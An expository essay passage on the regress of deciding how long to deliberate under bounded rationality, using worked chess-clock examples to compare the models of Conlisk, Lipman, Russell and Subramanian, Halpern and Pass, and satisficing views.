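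### Two chess players with the same clock

Suppose a newcomer and an expert reach the same position in separate games, with the same time left. Each has a natural move worth 0.5 points on average (the numbers here are invented), and can also take four minutes to check a sacrifice that is worth 0.9 if it works. Each minute used now loses the player 0.02 points later in the game. In sharp positions such sacrifices work half the time, so checking gains an average of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.12 points. In quiet positions they work one time in ten, so checking loses an average of 0.04 points.

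The expert sees at a glance whether the position is sharp. The newcomer can't tell, and thinks the two kinds equally likely. Checking gains 0.04 on average, so the newcomer should check. A newcomer who first found out which kind of position it was would gain 0.06 on average, so finding out is worth 0.02, or one minute on the clock. But if finding out is equally likely to take half a minute or two minutes, the time it takes is worth 0.025 on average, which is too much. Knowing beforehand how long it would take is worth 0.005, or 15 seconds, and the newcomer could then ask how long that would take to work out.

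The gains in this example shrink quickly, from 0.04 to 0.02 to 0.005. Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P), because the later problems are too convoluted to be sensible questions about behaviour. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that each further level takes much more effort to solve, while the benefits soon diminish. These are good practical reasons to stop early, but the gains need not shrink. An hour spent learning to recognise sharp positions could help the newcomer more than any single decision about whether to check a sacrifice, because the newcomer can use the lesson in every later game.

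### Allowing for the cost without complete rules

Under Good's type 2 rationality, an agent should allow for the cost of thinking, but there are no complete rules for doing so. The best defence of the idea is that a rough allowance is better than none. Good's agents already use judgment to set their probabilities, and they can use it to estimate the cost of thinking too. A newcomer who guesses that a minute is worth about 0.02 points, and stops when the position seems clear enough, will do better than one who ignores the clock. The economist Leif Johansen, whom Conlisk quotes, similarly concluded that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

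Conlisk's version of F(P) shows how much the agent has to judge. The agent starts with a rule-of-thumb decision that costs nothing, and deliberation moves it, with some random error, towards the perfect one. If X(T) is the decision after T units of effort, Π its payoff and C the cost of a unit, the agent chooses T to maximise

E[Π(X(T))] − C × T.

Suppose the newcomer's first idea is on average 0.24 points worse than the best move, and each minute of thought halves the gap. The first four minutes then gain 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.015 points. If the charge for thinking is 0.02 points a minute, the newcomer should stop after three minutes.

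Conlisk asks why someone who cannot find the best move should be able to find the best T, which is often the harder problem. The newcomer has to know that each minute of thought halves the gap, and nothing in the position shows this. But even an agent who gets T exactly right is far from an ideal calculator, since after three minutes the newcomer's move is still on average 0.03 points worse than the best one. The assumption that choosing T is free is therefore much weaker than the standard assumption that players always find the best move.

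In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian raise a different problem with type 2 rationality, which they interpret as choosing the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision separately. In chess, this means analysing whichever positions lead to the best move within the time limit, and working out which positions those are may take far longer than analysing them. They call Good's stopping rule for chess nearly practical but far from optimal, and doubt that an agent could justify using such a rule if it considers only one decision at a time.

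### Closing the hierarchy

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to include all the levels in a single model. In one example, an agent can take either $100 or an unknown amount, which is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime. Lipman represents this ignorance, as Halpern and Pass later did, with states of the world, some of them logically impossible. The agent rules out some of the states by calculating.

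The model grows in stages:

- D₀ is the set of actions, and S₀ represents what the agent is unsure of about them.
- D₁ contains every procedure for calculating about S₀ and then acting, including acting at once. S₁ represents what the agent is unsure of about these procedures, such as how long they take.
- D₂ adds procedures that also calculate about S₁, and so on.

The hierarchy closes at a level where the options already include every way of reducing the agent's remaining uncertainty. Lipman proves that such a level always exists if no single calculation can reveal too much. Without this condition, every set of states would have its own calculation. Any collection of states has more subsets than members, so there would always be too many calculations for the states to describe the agent's uncertainty about all of them.

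The hierarchy may close only beyond all the finite levels. A procedure might calculate first about S₀, then about S₁, then about S₂, and so on without limit. It would draw on every finite level, so it would belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the levels through the transfinite numbers of set theory, until he reaches one so high that no single procedure can draw on levels all the way up to it. Every procedure then already belongs to some lower level, so no new ones appear.

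A time limit, such as a chess clock, simplifies the hierarchy. If every calculation takes some minimum time, a player can do only a limited number before time runs out. If each calculation also has finitely many possible results and reveals only finitely many things, the hierarchy closes at its first infinite level, which collects D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on.

The theorist builds this hierarchy, and the agent never has to think through it. Lipman's agent takes the option that looks best, which for the newcomer might be to play the natural move at once. Lipman argues that we must assume this, because nothing could explain why someone would pass over the option they think best. The model therefore shows that one can assume an optimal choice of procedure without contradiction.

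Lipman's model is much less useful for finding out which procedures are good. A newcomer who wrongly believes that thinking never helps will always move at once, and in the model this is the best choice given how things look to that player. To predict what a particular newcomer will do, the theorist also has to know how every option looks to them, including options for deciding how to decide. Conlisk and Thorstad both doubt that the limit of such a hierarchy of options describes a problem any real decision maker faces.

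Philippe Mongin, who co-wrote one of the three papers Conlisk found, later returned to the regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, which questions whether optimising is always rational. According to Thorstad, Mongin found that the regress has a solution only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world. Such deliberation would usually be irrational, because it ignores the evidence.

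### Letting a designer choose

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having someone other than the agent choose the program. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the average score of program l when M runs it in these environments. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs a program l* for which

V(l*, M, E) = max over l in L of V(l, M, E).

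The score reflects any delay, because a program that computes for too long acts too late. Some program in L always meets this standard, whereas a perfectly rational agent would have to act without taking any time to calculate. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs must have the best average score against a given population of chess grandmasters under tournament rules, although Russell and Subramanian cannot say which.

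They do find the best program in simpler cases. Suppose a program can use any of several procedures, where procedure i takes time tᵢ and leads to an action worth qᵢ on average, and every unit of time costs c. They prove that the best program runs only one procedure, the one with the highest

qᵢ − c × tᵢ.

A chess teacher could use this to choose a routine for a pupil:

| Routine | Average score | Minutes | Net at 0.02 a minute | Net at 0.01 a minute |
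|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the natural move | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Check captures only | 0.60 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Analyse fully | 0.66 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The pupil should check only captures if the charge is 0.02 a minute, and analyse fully if it is 0.01. The teacher does the same subtraction as in Good's formula for the worth of a program, but does it once for all positions, and the pupil just follows the routine.

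When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run several procedures in turn, so that a rough answer is ready if time runs out. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at random intervals. It had 40 neural networks to choose from, the slower ones being more accurate. At the best rate of arrival, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network. The number of steps in one of their methods for finding such a sequence is proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. If the networks take 1, 2, ..., 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million. The designer does this calculation once, and the machine uses the resulting sequence for every letter.

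The equivalent calculation is infeasible for chess. A designer who counts the computation used to search for a program has to decide how long to search, which raises the same question again. If the program makes enough decisions, the search computation per decision can still become very small, which is probably the best practical argument for choosing programs instead of single deliberations.

Human players don't have a designer, but the definition still applies to them. The newcomer and the expert each have a best way of playing that their own brain could carry out, and the expert is presumably closer to theirs. Learning can take the place of a designer's calculation. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned procedure in their simple programs is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting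 program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best. With errors of 0.01 and 0.005, it loses at most 0.02. However, the learning happens outside the agent in their model, so the agent is not charged for it.

The definition also takes the grandmasters' play as given. If two designers each choose a program to beat the other's, each has a best reply to the other's program, but there may be no pair of programs that are best replies to each other. This happens in rock-paper-scissors when randomising lowers a player's payoff.

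### Experience and thinking machines

Halpern and Pass instead assume players experienced enough to know what the machines do and cost. This describes an expert well, since the expert has learned these things over thousands of earlier games. A prediction of the expert's play can therefore leave out the effort of learning them. A newcomer has the same time on the clock but has yet to learn any of this.

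Experience does not always teach people how long to think, either. Conlisk argues that an agent learns the right amount of deliberation from a series of problems only under rather delicate conditions. The problems must stay hard enough that thinking takes effort, the same amount of effort must be right for all of them, and the agent must learn that amount. A player who has learned to spend three minutes on a typical move may still spend the wrong amount of time on an unusual one.

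In their paper's conclusion, Halpern and Pass sketch a model that would suit the newcomer better. Each player starts with a few machines that they understand, and one of the available machines is "thinking". Running it may produce new machines, or better estimates of how complex the known ones are and what they achieve. The player can stop and act at any point, or go back to thinking. Their example is a chess player trying to find interesting lines of play.

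Suppose the newcomer has found only the natural move, worth 0.5. Thinking for a minute lowers the payoff by 0.02, and the newcomer guesses that it has a 30% chance of producing an idea worth 0.6. The expected gain from thinking is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the newcomer should think. If the minute produces nothing and the newcomer now puts the chance at 15%, another minute would bring an expected loss of 0.005, so the newcomer should move. At each point the newcomer chooses the best option they know about.

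The 30% is a guess about ideas the newcomer has not had yet. Halpern and Pass say it would be fairly easy to have machines compute such probabilities and to charge for this, but then it is unclear what the best decision is for a player who has no probability yet. The regress remains, but the newcomer needs only a rough guess about what another minute will bring, not exact knowledge of every possible machine.

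### Rules that are good enough

Those who follow Simon would give up optimising at every level and satisfice instead, taking the first option that is good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed this as a way out of the regress. At some level the agent stops deliberating, satisfices and acts. (Callebaut, in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, points out that people often confuse satisficing with Simon's broader idea of bounded rationality, which covers the limits on decision makers in general.)

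This answer is strongest when nobody has to choose the rule. Players learn rules such as "never leave a piece where the opponent can take it for nothing" from teachers, books and defeats. They can apply such a rule without knowing the value of the best move or of a minute of thinking time. Defenders of simple rules, or *heuristics*, add that people can't do many of the calculations that optimising would require, and that simple rules sometimes give better results than complicated ones.

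Thorstad replies that a satisficer still has to set the standard, choose the order in which to look at the options, and know when to lower the standard if nothing meets it. People often deliberate about these things, and then the regress continues. Stopping without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result either. A chess beginner who plays the first move that loses no piece will avoid many disasters, but an expert who used the same rule would miss winning combinations they could have found in a few seconds. To see that the rule suits the beginner better, we have to compare its results with those of other rules, which means asking again which rule does best for a given player.

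One of Russell and Subramanian's theorems shows that satisficing can be close to the best design. Their program runs, in turn, the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time, and stops as soon as an answer reaches a set quality. On a machine about four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program built for a particular time cost. If a good answer takes slightly more than 4 units, for example, the program has to wait for the 8-unit procedure and finishes after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, less than four times as long. But in the theorem the set quality is the one that the specially built program would reach, so the satisficing program relies on an optimisation that someone else has done.

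### Judging a player and advising one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one: judging how well somebody decides and telling them how to decide. The philosopher Thomas Icard is mainly concerned with judging. In *Resource Rationality* (2023), he assesses agents from outside, using probabilities and utilities that need not be the agent's own. His conclusions are conditional on the agent's limits and on what it means for things to go well for the agent. Given both, a certain way of proceeding is the best the agent can do.

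The regress does not arise for this kind of judgment, because the agent doesn't have to do the calculation. We could have the newcomer play 1,000 games with a rule of three minutes a move and 1,000 with a rule of one minute, then compare the scores. This would show which rule is better for the newcomer, even if nobody knows the best possible rule. The models of Lipman, Russell and Subramanian, and Halpern and Pass work well as outside descriptions, provided the person using them has the costs right.

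Thorstad also judges from outside, but judges the action and the deliberation separately. Suppose the expert has a minute left, plays a natural move at once and misses a forced win. Simon held in 1976 that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Most theorists of bounded rationality have agreed, so they would call the expert's move rational. Thorstad would say the expert was right to move quickly but made the wrong move. This seems closer to how chess players talk after a game, and it explains why the expert can regret the move without regretting the decision to hurry.

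Thorstad holds that each level is a separate problem with its own best answer, and that people face only the few levels at which they can make choices, so they don't need to solve the whole hierarchy at once. But Thorstad offers this as a standard for judging decisions rather than a method for making them. A newcomer can't use it to work out how long to think, because the only answer it gives is "as long as it is worth it".

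A newcomer must be able to follow advice without first solving the problem it is meant to solve. "Check every capture, then move within three minutes" is advice of this kind. A coach who has watched many beginners can give it, and has then done the work of choosing the newcomer's machine. The coach must also have stopped looking for better advice at some point, probably without calculating whether it was time to stop. A newcomer without a coach has to do the same at the board. In the position with the sacrifice, a newcomer who checks it without first working out whether the position is sharp loses at most 0.02 points, or one minute on the clock.
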